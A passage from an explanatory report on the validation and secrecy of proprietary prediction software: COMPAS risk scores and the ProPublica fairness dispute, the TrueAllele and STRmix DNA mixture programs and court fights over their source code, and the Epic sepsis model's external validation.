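The main published test of COMPAS by its developer, Northpointe, is Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret's *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (2009). They followed 2,328 people on probation and concluded that most of the scales predicted reoffending within generally acceptable ranges. The overall concordance was 0.68, meaning that COMPAS ranked about 68% of pairs of people correctly. Concordance is similar to the AUC but also takes account of how soon people reoffend. The study cited a rule of thumb that 0.70 or more is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate, which puts COMPAS slightly below satisfactory.

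Outsiders have obtained similar results. The news organisation ProPublica tested the scores in Broward County, Florida. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a concordance of 0.66 using the ten-point scores and 0.64 using only the low, medium and high labels. *An Analysis of Prisoner Reentry and Parole Risk Using COMPAS* followed 91,334 California parolees for up to two years and reports an AUC of 0.70 for any new arrest, with weaker results for violent crime. New York State's own study judged the accuracy of the general score satisfactory. But an early California study in 2007 found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates, though the state's final report in 2010 called it reliable.

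These comparisons are rough because the studies covered different populations and followed them for different periods. But they suggest that Brennan and colleagues didn't greatly exaggerate how well COMPAS ranks people. The dispute that made COMPAS famous was about which people's risk it misjudges.

### ProPublica's error rates

ProPublica used Florida's public records law to obtain the scores of everyone Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the pretrial scores and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica counted people as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor offences. It treated both medium and high scores as predictions that someone would reoffend.

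| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share not flagged among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share who reoffended among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. White reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low score. When only high scores counted as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the ratio rose to about three to one.

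Northpointe replied that the proper test was positive predictive value, because a judge should be able to read a medium or high score the same way whatever the defendant's race. The bottom row of the table shows that COMPAS roughly met this test. Two of the reply's three authors, Brennan and Dieterich, had worked on the 2009 validation.

ProPublica's summary of overall accuracy also depended on its choice of measure. It wrote that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, but that figure is the positive predictive value, and COMPAS classified 65% of all defendants correctly. For violent crime, ProPublica gave a figure of 20%. Only about 11% of the people in that analysis committed a violent offence within two years, and positive predictive value tends to be low when the outcome is rare, as in the X-ray screening example.

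### How both sides could be right

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) used a simple identity to show how the measures constrain one another. In a group of N people, a share p reoffend, and the score has a false positive rate FPR, a false negative rate FNR and a positive predictive value PPV.

The tool flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people who reoffend and N × (1 − p) × FPR people who do not. Since a share PPV of those flagged reoffend, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for every correctly flagged one. Therefore:

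N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any set of counts, including ProPublica's. For Black defendants the three factors are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, which multiply to 0.45. For white defendants they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which multiply to 0.23.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of reoffending of 50% and 40%, and a tool has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 of the other 600 people, a false positive rate of about 27%. Unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly,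 the designer can generally make the false positive rates equal only by making one of the other two measures unequal.

The identity shows that some imbalance was unavoidable if COMPAS scores were to mean the same thing for both races, but not that it had to be this large or take this form. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of about 1.6. Another factor of about 1.4 arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. The slightly higher positive predictive value for Black defendants partly offsets these factors.

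Chouldechova calculated that if Black defendants had the same false positive rate and positive predictive value as white defendants, their false negative rate would rise to about 70%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the positive predictive values differ a little, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, which positive predictive value measures. A defendant who will not reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk. Both measures are reasonable, but each favoured the side that chose it. A reader would have thought COMPAS fair after seeing only Northpointe's measure, the first, and biased after seeing only ProPublica's. Readers could examine both because ProPublica published its data and calculations, which did not require either side to disclose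 the COMPAS formula.

Both measures also share a weakness, because they equate reoffending with a new arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders of one race, the recorded base rates are wrong, and so are the other figures in the table. Access to the model wouldn't solve this problem.

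### What outsiders learned without the model

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS was better than much simpler methods. They gave people recruited online short descriptions of Broward County defendants and asked who would reoffend. The pooled answers were right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. A simple statistical model using only age and number of previous convictions performed about as well as COMPAS.

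Rudin and colleagues cite several other studies in which simple rules matched more complex models. They accept that Northpointe spent years on painstaking research and that trade secret protection can reward such work. But they argue that courts don't need to pay for a secret score if academics can produce an equally accurate rule that anyone can check. Their argument is persuasive for the risk scores but doesn't cover the needs assessment, which has a different purpose.

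They also tried to reconstruct how COMPAS uses age. In Northpointe's formula, age and age at first arrest are the only terms that can lower the score. Someone whose first arrest is the current one, and who has the lowest possible value on every subscale, should therefore have the lowest raw score for their age. If the published formula is correct, these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

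Instead, the line bent. For general reoffending, the lowest score fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS probably doesn't treat age the way its documentation describes. After subtracting this estimated effect of age, they found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race, whereas ProPublica had found that race mattered even after allowing for age, sex and criminal record. They blame ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age, which isn't quite fair because ProPublica's published model sorted defendants into three age bands. However, such wide bands could also miss part of the effect.

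The reconstruction assumes that the data include at least one lowest-risk person at nearly every age. Rudin and colleagues could check this fairly well for criminal history, but they had no data on the 12 work and education items or the 10 substance abuse items. If older people with clean records tended to have worse answers on those items, the line might bend even if the formula were linear in age. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses could be verified only by the designers of COMPAS.

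They also found people with long criminal histories and low scores, but couldn't tell whether staff had entered the data wrongly, the software had miscalculated, or COMPAS gives criminal history less weight than they expected.

The developer, equivant, replied to Dressel and Farid in 2018 that most of the 137 items belong to the needs assessment and that the risk score has only six inputs. In Rudin and colleagues' table, the three subscales in the general reoffending score use 26 items between them, so calling that score a 137-variable model does exaggerate its complexity. But equivant's reply also weakens the case for secrecy, because a short formula is easier to explain to a defendant.

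### Do designers' studies report better results?

Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk tools in 2013 and found that, for most of them, only one or two American studies had examined the tool's validity, often conducted by its developers. An authorship effect, in which designers' studies tend to report better performance than independent ones, would therefore affect much of the evidence available to courts.

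Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, looked for this effect in 83 studies of nine widely used tools, not including COMPAS. The studies covered 104 separate samples, totalling 30,165 people. A designer of the tool being studied wrote or co-wrote the research on 12 of the samples, and the other 92 were independent.

They measured performance with the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds that the tool flags someone who offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not:

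diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

A useless tool has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1, and higher values are better. ProPublica's counts for COMPAS give (2,035 × 2,681) / (1,282 × 1,216), or about 3.5. Unlike positive predictive value, the ratio doesn't automatically change when offending becomes more or less common.

The designers' samples had an average ratio of 6.22, compared with 3.08 in the independent samples. That is a large difference, but it doesn't mean the tools were right twice as often in the designers' samples. For a tool that is equally accurate for offenders and non-offenders, a ratio of 3.08 corresponds to classifying about 64% of each group correctly, and 6.22 to about 71%.

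Designers may get better results for honest reasons. They know the tool well and may train its users more carefully. Singh and colleagues found that neither users' training nor how closely users agreed with each other explained the gap. However, training was reported for only 37 of the samples, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Designers may also choose populations that suit the tool. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for type of offence and the age and ethnic mix of the samples, the estimated authorship effect was slightly larger but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

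The result also depended on the threshold. The main analysis counted people at moderate risk as flagged, but when Singh and colleagues counted only high-risk people, they found no clear authorship effect. With only 12 designer samples, the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Designers may also have left their worst results unpublished, which would produce the kind of selective evidence described earlier. None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed this conflict of interest, although 6 of the 16 journals involved asked authors to disclose conflicts.

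Other reviews have reached mixed conclusions. Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, examined three tools and found an average correlation with reoffending of 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in independent ones. The difference remained when they excluded each tool's initial validation, so it did not come only from testing tools on the data used to build them. Designers of two of the tools replied with a new analysis that included unpublished studies and found similar results in designers' and independent studies, but Singh and colleagues point out that the designers did not test the difference statistically.

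In *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity* (2011), Andrews, Bonta and colleagues studied the Level of Service tools, which members of their team had designed. They too found better results in studies by people connected with the tools, and suggested that these researchers carried out the assessments more faithfully. The effect was no longer significant once they controlled for whether a study was Canadian. But the tools' designers are Canadian, so the effects of country and authorship are hard to separate.

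Even if careful use explains the whole difference, a court should still be wary of the designers' figure, because it would show how well the tool can work when experts supervise its use. A county with hurried staff should expect something closer to the independent results.

The most relevant later review is *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022). It covered 11 sentencing tools, this time including COMPAS, and again found that developers' studies typically reported higher AUCs. In large independent studies, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Seena Fazel was also an author of the 2013 study, so this is not an entirely separate replication. Fazel and colleagues also praise a tool called OxRec for its AUC of 0.76, citing a paper that both developed and validated OxRec and had Fazel as lead author.

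The review included only three validations of COMPAS: the developer's, a small independent study and a large independent study of 25,009 parolees. It left out the New York and ProPublica analyses. On the available figures, there is little sign that who ran a study affected how well COMPAS was found to rank people, since the developer's 0.68 lies between ProPublica's 0.66 and California's 0.70.

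## DNA mixture software: secret code and developer-written validation

Police often swab objects that several people have touched, such as a gun or a door handle, and the sample may contain DNA from three or four of them. TrueAllele and STRmix are proprietary programs that estimate how strongly such a mixture points to a particular suspect. Mark Perlin's company Cybergenetics, in Pittsburgh, makes TrueAllele. Two public bodies, New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research and Forensic Science South Australia, developed STRmix.

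DNA mixture programs supply evidence of guilt, and sometimes most of it, whereas COMPAS played a part in Eric Loomis's sentence. When police investigated Billy Ray Johnson, human analysts could conclude little from the three- and four-person DNA mixtures. TrueAllele produced statistics for 33 items, and eight of them linked Johnson to three crimes. His conviction rested largely on that analysis, and the defence never saw the program's source code.

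### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

A forensic laboratory examines about twenty locations where people's DNA varies. At each location a person has two versions, or alleles, one from each parent, and analysts label them with numbers. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and a machine draws a chart with a peak for each allele it detects.

Suppose a sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At one location the victim has alleles 12 and 14, the suspect has 15 and 17, and the chart shows all four. If the suspect is the other contributor, the chart should show these four alleles, so its probability is 1. If the other contributor is a stranger, that person must also have 15 and 17. If allele 15 makes up 10% of the alleles in the population and allele 17 makes up 20%, the chance of this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.04, or 25. Ratios from separate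 locations multiply, so twenty locations like this one would give about 10²⁸.

Weak samples are harder to interpret because an allele can fail to show up by chance, which analysts call drop-out. Suppose the chart shows only 12, 14 and 15. The suspect could still be the contributor if allele 17 dropped out. Let d be the chance that any one copy of an allele from the other person drops out. Assume the victim's alleles always appear and there are no false peaks. If the suspect contributed, the probability of this chart is (1 − d) × d.

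Three kinds of stranger could also have produced it. About 1% of people have two copies of allele 15. If 12 and 14 together make up 30% of the population's alleles, another 6% have 15 and one of the victim's alleles, which the victim's own peaks would hide. A further 12% have 15 and some other allele, which must have dropped out. The probability of the chart if a stranger contributed is therefore:

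0.01 × (1 − d²) + 0.06 × (1 − d) + 0.12 × (1 − d) × d

| Assumed chance of drop-out | Probability if the suspect contributed | Probability if a stranger did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.075 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.076 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.068 | 3.7 |

A ratio below 1 favours the stranger, so the same chart points slightly away from the suspect if drop-out is rare, and towards the suspect if it is common. The difference is small at one location, but over twenty locations like this one, changing the assumption from 10% to 30% would multiply the final figure by about 15 million.

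TrueAllele and STRmix also use the heights of the peaks, since a person who left more DNA produces taller ones, and they don't use a single drop-out rate. STRmix generates millions of hypothetical profiles and weighs them by how well they explain the chart, as the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025) describes. But people still make choices that affect the result. The laboratory sets a height below which it ignores peaks as probable noise, and an analyst usually has to estimate how many people contributed.

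### What a test on known samples can establish

A tester can mix DNA from known people and check whether a program includes the right ones, but this doesn't reveal what the likelihood ratio should have been. The ratio describes how much an incomplete chart should sway someone who doesn't know who contributed, and that depends on the model and its assumptions. The US standards agency NIST reviewed the field in *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) and concluded that for any given sample "there is no single, true likelihood ratio".

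Testers can still count how often a program wrongly supports including a non-contributor or excluding a contributor. They can also check calibration, meaning whether its ratios are right on average. In a well-calibrated program, a ratio of 1,000 turns up a thousand times as often for contributors as for non-contributors, so no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If testers compare 100,000 non-contributors with mixtures and 500 score that high, the program is overstating the evidence.

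For the same reason, testers can't easily check the enormous ratios that juries hear. Checking a ratio of a billion directly takes more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors. Importance sampling reduces that number by simulating mostly the rare people who would score high, then correcting for this selection.

A program can also be well calibrated on average while overstating the evidence from faint four-person mixtures and understating it from easy ones. But two well-calibrated programs can give different ratios for the same sample because one uses more of the data, so a disagreement doesn't prove that either is faulty.

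### Who wrote the validation studies

In a letter defending TrueAllele, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) list eight peer-reviewed validation studies of the program. Perlin is an author of seven. Staff of Virginia's state laboratory wrote the eighth, and two of them had also written one of the other seven with Perlin. That study, *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014), compared the program with two manual methods on 92 mixtures from 72 criminal cases. Nobody knows for certain who contributed to a real crime sample, so a casework study can show that a program extracts more information from the data than analysts do, but not how often it is wrong. Other studies on the list used samples from known contributors.

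More has been published on STRmix, but its developers wrote much of that too. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2021) lists tests of how well STRmix tells donors from non-donors, how it handles faint samples and how sensitive it is to laboratory settings. Developers of all three programs it covers helped write the review. This doesn't show that the results are inflated, but the authorship effect in studies of reoffending tools is a reason to want tests by people who didn't develop the software.

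In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists advising the White House, asked for groups unconnected with the developers to test DNA mixture programs and establish their limits. It considered the programs a clear improvement on older methods, but on the evidence then available it accepted them only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

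In 2019 Janet Neff, a federal judge in Michigan, treated those numbers almost as a legal limit. She excluded a STRmix result because the suspect's supposed share of a three-person mixture was well below 20% (Grits for Breakfast, *Digesting new Daubert opinion on DNA*, 2019). An appeals court reversed the decision in 2021.

STRmix's developers answered PCAST in 2018 with a study by Jo-Anne Bright and many co-authors, which pooled the internal validation tests of 31 laboratories. It covered 2,825 mixtures of three to six people, and according to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, STRmix performed consistently across different test kits, instruments and mixture proportions. The study gave a substantial answer on the number of contributors, and it is harder for a developer to shape results that 31 laboratories produced. But it met PCAST's request for independence less well than its request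 for a wide range of mixtures, because the developers led the analysis and the laboratories were testing software they intended to use.

Butler and colleagues then asked whether an outsider could check such claims from public data. They published a draft review in June 2021, received 63 sets of comments and issued the final version in December 2024. They found 72 published studies of these programs, but internal validation summaries from only 20 laboratories. Many of the studies omitted details needed to check them, such as individual likelihood ratios or how many alleles the contributors shared. The review concluded that public validation data were not detailed enough for an independent assessment of reliability.

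Some laboratories replied that auditors had already checked their validation studies. But auditors use a checklist to determine whether a laboratory has carried out each type of study, and an audit gives them no way to judge how well the method performed. The laboratories also invited the NIST team to inspect their data in private. The team declined because this would only replace trust in the laboratories with trust in NIST.

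The final version says that no general verdict on the reliability of these ratios would be possible even if every laboratory published everything, since there is no true ratio to compare them with. A court needs the program's record on known samples as complex as the one in the case. NIST lists 14 items that laboratories should publish for each test, including the amount of DNA, the threshold and the resulting ratio.

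### Two programs and one drug package

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a criminal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same evidence, a faint two-person DNA mixture from a package of drugs. William Thompson, a specialist in forensic evidence, had advised the prosecution. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed DNA. TrueAllele calculated that it was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable, depending on the reference population.

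Both results favoured the defendant, but the difference could still matter. If other evidence had put the odds at 100 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was in the sample, the STRmix result would lower them to about 4 to 1, still in favour, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would make them 12,000 to 1 against.

Thompson examined the sample location by location and traced the gap to small differences in modelling, the peak threshold and the estimated share of each contributor. TrueAllele also seemed to use an improvised rule to assign ratios at some locations. Thompson concluded that such analysis rests on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and that developers should test the programs on known samples closely resembling the evidence.

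Perlin, Butt and Wilson gave a simpler explanation. TrueAllele had used 210 peaks, whereas STRmix, with the laboratory's threshold of 40 units of peak height, had used 24. They ran STRmix again at other thresholds:

| Threshold | Peaks used | STRmix ratio in favour of non-contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (the reported result) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

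STRmix's result at the lowest of these thresholds was close to TrueAllele's. They also denied that TrueAllele's rule was improvised, saying it came from a validation study presented at a conference in 2013.

The experiment accounts for most of the gap, but it also supports Thompson's point about assumptions, because changing one laboratory setting changed a single program's output by a factor of about nine million. The ratio fell when the number of peaks rose from 38 to 54, so more data did not always produce a stronger result, contrary to what the letter suggests. Some very low peaks are noise, and validation has to show whether a program can use them safely.

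STRmix's developers agreed that more similar inputs would have produced more similar outputs. But they rejected Thompson's suggestion that analysts should try several thresholds in each case, because an analyst would then have several ratios and no principled way to choose between them. They think a laboratory should set its threshold in advance, at the point where lower peaks stop being reliable data. This is sensible and also prevents an analyst from picking the most convenient figure. However, a jury that hears only the final ratio won't know how much it depended on the threshold.

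In a 2024 study summarised by Butler and colleagues, Susan Greenspoon and colleagues made 152 comparisons between TrueAllele and STRmix, using 48 DNA mixtures from known people. The two programs' likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52% of comparisons and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26%. Most of the large gaps wouldn't have changed the conclusion, but in about 9% of all comparisons the difference could have. For one four-person mixture, TrueAllele's figure was more than ten million to one against a person having contributed and STRmix's was more than a million to one in favour, so one of them was badly misleading.

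The programs tend to agree more when there is plenty of DNA. Cybergenetics (2022) lists results from several programs in the case of Martell Chubbs, whom California prosecutors charged in 2012 with a 1977 murder. STRmix gave about 25 quadrillion and TrueAllele about 1.6 quintillion. TrueAllele's number is 66 times larger, but a jury would have no reason to treat the two differently.

Results depend on the analyst's choices as well as the software. When three laboratories ran STRmix on identical input files, more than 92% of the likelihood ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. In a proficiency test on a four-person mixture, participants chose their own settings and often used different programs. Their estimates of the number of contributors ranged from three to five, and their ratios from 100 to 10²⁸. Seven participants wrongly excluded a true contributor.

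### Should the defence see the code?

Chubbs asked for TrueAllele's source code to find out what assumptions were built into it. According to Quimbee's case summary, *People v. Chubbs*, the program's developer testified that nobody needed the code to judge the program's reliability, and that competitors could easily copy the program if the code became public. The trial judge accepted that the code was a trade secret but ordered it disclosed under a protective order, which limits who may see material and what they may do with it. The appeals court overturned the disclosure order because Chubbs had not shown specifically why the code was necessary. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016.

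In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, the law professor Rebecca Wexler (2018) argues that criminal cases should have no trade secret privilege, which lets its holder withhold evidence altogether. At least 21 American states have this privilege in their evidence rules. Wexler thinks protective orders are enough, since courts already use them for sensitive material such as witnesses' medical records. Some developers refuse access even under a protective order. One California defence lawyer protested to a judge, "I've been a lawyer for 30 years and I've never violated a court order", but still didn't get the evidence.

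Wexler also argues that the privilege encourages owners to claim too much and places an unfair burden on defendants. The Chubbs ruling illustrates this burden, since a defendant can hardly identify a flaw in code that nobody outside the company has read. Rules from civil lawsuits also do not fully suit criminal trials, because the parties have different rights to demand information from each other. Boing Boing (2018) reprinted the article's conclusion, where Wexler writes that evidence rules should take account of such differences.

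The developers' stronger argument is that running a program on thousands of known mixtures will reveal how often it includes innocent people, which reading the code won't. Such black-box testing looks only at the program's inputs and outputs. It also catches errors in the underlying science, which a programmer reading the code could easily miss.

But black-box tests can miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples. Reviewing the code can reveal more, as it did in New York. The city's medical examiner's office wrote a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it from 2011 in more than a thousand cases. The office kept the code secret until 2016, when a federal judge ordered it to give the code to the defence in a gun case. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer working for the defence, found a function that the published descriptions of FST didn't mention. It removed a location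 from the calculation when the alleles detected there were, taken together, very common. ProPublica persuaded the court to make the code public in 2017.

The laboratory said the function was a minor change that didn't affect the method. Leaving out a location can raise or lower the ratio, so the function's existence doesn't prove FST favoured the prosecution. But courts had been judging a program that differed from the one described to them, and testing alone would probably not have revealed this.

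Publishing the code isn't enough either. EuroForMix, a rival to the two commercial programs, is open source, so anyone can read its code. Butler and colleagues note that researchers found a coding error in it in 2021, when they compared its results with STRmix's on the same mixtures. Reading the code and comparing results reveal different faults, and a program that affects people's liberty should probably undergo both checks.

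### Pickett and Caneiro

Prosecutors in Hudson County, New Jersey, wanted to use a TrueAllele result against Corey Pickett, and the trial judge refused to let the defence examine the software's code. In February 2021, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey disagreed, ruling in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) that an independent expert could review the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence. The Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief supporting access on behalf of the nonprofit Upturn, welcomed the ruling in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021).

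At that time, New Jersey judges in criminal cases asked whether the relevant scientific community generally accepted a method. Prosecutors could cite published studies and the many courts in other states that had admitted TrueAllele, but neither satisfied the appeals judges. The judges discussed earlier software failures and concluded that "software is not immune from error" (quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*). Within two weeks of the decision, STRmix's makers published corrections to what they said were mistakes about their program in several of the case's briefs (STRmix, 2021).

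Pickett gave the defence a right to examine TrueAllele's code, but did not decide whether the program was reliable. In March 2025 another New Jersey judge, Marc Lemieux, ruled on the reliability of STRmix in the case of Paul Caneiro, who was accused of murdering four members of a family. The defence wanted to exclude all of the STRmix evidence. By then New Jersey had adopted a broader test, under which judges also consider whether a method can be tested, its error rates, its standards and its record of peer review.

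The two sides called a total of twelve experts during the twelve-day hearing. Lemieux described the prosecution's experts as developers and early proponents of STRmix, and scientists who use it in their daily work. The defence's experts included the computer scientists Adams, who had examined FST, and Mats Heimdahl, who had supported code review in Pickett. The defence experts argued that STRmix needed a comprehensive code review before a court could call it reliable, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. They had read the supporting documents and, as the judge put it, "gone no further".

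The Superior Court of New Jersey found STRmix reliable in general, as both laboratories used it, and on the samples in the case, although it thought some of those samples were suitable subjects for vigorous cross-examination. The decision shows the limits of a right to inspect code. STRmix's owners have long let defence experts read the code under a confidentiality agreement, but a proper review takes skilled people a long time. If nobody pays for one, a judge can rely only on the test results, most of which developers and users produced.

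### Proposed changes to the law

The federal courts' rule-makers have been studying machine-generated evidence for more than three years, and in May 2025 they approved a draft rule for public comment. Under proposed Rule 707, quoted in Bexis (2025), machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet the requirements that already apply to expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule would close a loophole, but it would probably make little difference to TrueAllele or STRmix, because prosecutors normally present the programs' results through an analyst or a developer. It also does not address access to source code.

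The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called it overly broad, and the American Bar Association thought it redundant. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the committee that oversees the federal rules sent the proposal back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) says the rule-makers planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026.

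The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would go much further. It would stop owners from using trade secrets to keep evidence from criminal defendants and would have NIST set testing standards for forensic software. Wexler's CV (2025) lists the 2021 version of the bill among the proposals to write the article's argument into law. Representative Mark Takano introduced the bill in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but it failed to pass each time.

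## The Epic sepsis alert: a developer's accuracy figures against hospitals' own

A hospital chooses its prediction software, unlike a defendant, who has no say in which DNA program a crime laboratory uses. The hospital can therefore ask the developer for evidence before buying and test the software on its own patients afterwards. A 2020 interview study suggests that hospitals asked for fairly little evidence.

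### What developers withheld and what buyers wanted

For *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software* (2020), Rai, Sharma and Silcox interviewed 26 people from four venture capital firms, five small or academic developers, three large developers, and five hospitals or other care providers, for 30 to 45 minutes each. They found many of the interviewees through a private workshop and personal referrals, so the answers show which views existed in the industry but not how common each was.

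Every investor and developer called training data a key competitive advantage, and most thought it mattered more than anything else they owned. They would share summary statistics, such as the demographic make-up of the patients, but not the records themselves. All but one would also have withheld the records from the FDA unless it required them for approval. The exception, an academic developer, pointed out that the FDA can keep trade secrets confidential, and that a summary may miss quirks of the original hospital that affect how the model performs elsewhere. Developers also guarded details of the trained model, such as the number of layers in a neural network and the weights that connect them.

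They gave competition as the reason, not patient privacy. Rai and colleagues note that privacy is a justification the public accepts more readily, so a firm with commercial motives might prefer to cite it.

None of the developers knew of the FDA ever asking for full training data, and several doubted it had the capacity to use them. The hospitals wanted performance figures and facts about the training population, but said they didn't necessarily need details of the model. One thought even major health systems might lack staff who could use such details. The hospitals also put little emphasis on tests with completely independent data, especially for lower-risk software or if they planned to run their own tests. Rai and colleagues concluded that some buyers may accept results from a held-back part of the training data. Such results are a reasonable starting point only for a hospital that then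 tests the software itself.

The FDA's standards varied too. Rai and colleagues examined four image-reading devices that had gone through the most rigorous review they knew the FDA had used for machine-learning software. The developer of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The developer of QuantX, which helps radiologists assess breast scans, ran one study on the training images and another on 111 separate cases. The developer of OsteoDetect, which finds wrist fractures, used 1,000 images from a "validation database" that may or may not have come from the same source as the training images. The FDA's public documents described the training data for only one of the four, QuantX.

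### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software that covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 Epic added a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of American hospital deaths. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors often miss them.

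The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 by weighting and adding up vital signs, laboratory results and other entries from a patient's record, and updates it several times an hour. Epic built the model on pooled data from three health care organisations that it did not name, and hospitals began using it without FDA review. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

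Epic's internal documentation and results the company had reported with researchers at other health systems gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. Michigan's alert threshold was 6, and the published totals give these results:

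| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 or more | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

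MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. This is a common misreading of the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks pairs of patients. The table shows that the model classified 80% of stays correctly, but that figure means little because an alarm that never went off would have been right 93% of the time.

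Wong, Otles and colleagues also estimated what the alerts would have added to ordinary care. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly, which is 7% of the sepsis cases and about one in every 38 alerts. Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described on a podcast a patient with lung disease whose breathlessness and fast heartbeat set off the warning two or three times a day. He said nurses who saw it kept wondering whether they were failing the patient.

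### How the sepsis rate changes the value of an alert

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, falls when a condition is rare, as in the X-ray screening example, so Michigan's 12% doesn't by itself show that the model is bad. The calculation needs the model's specificity, which is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves unflagged:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

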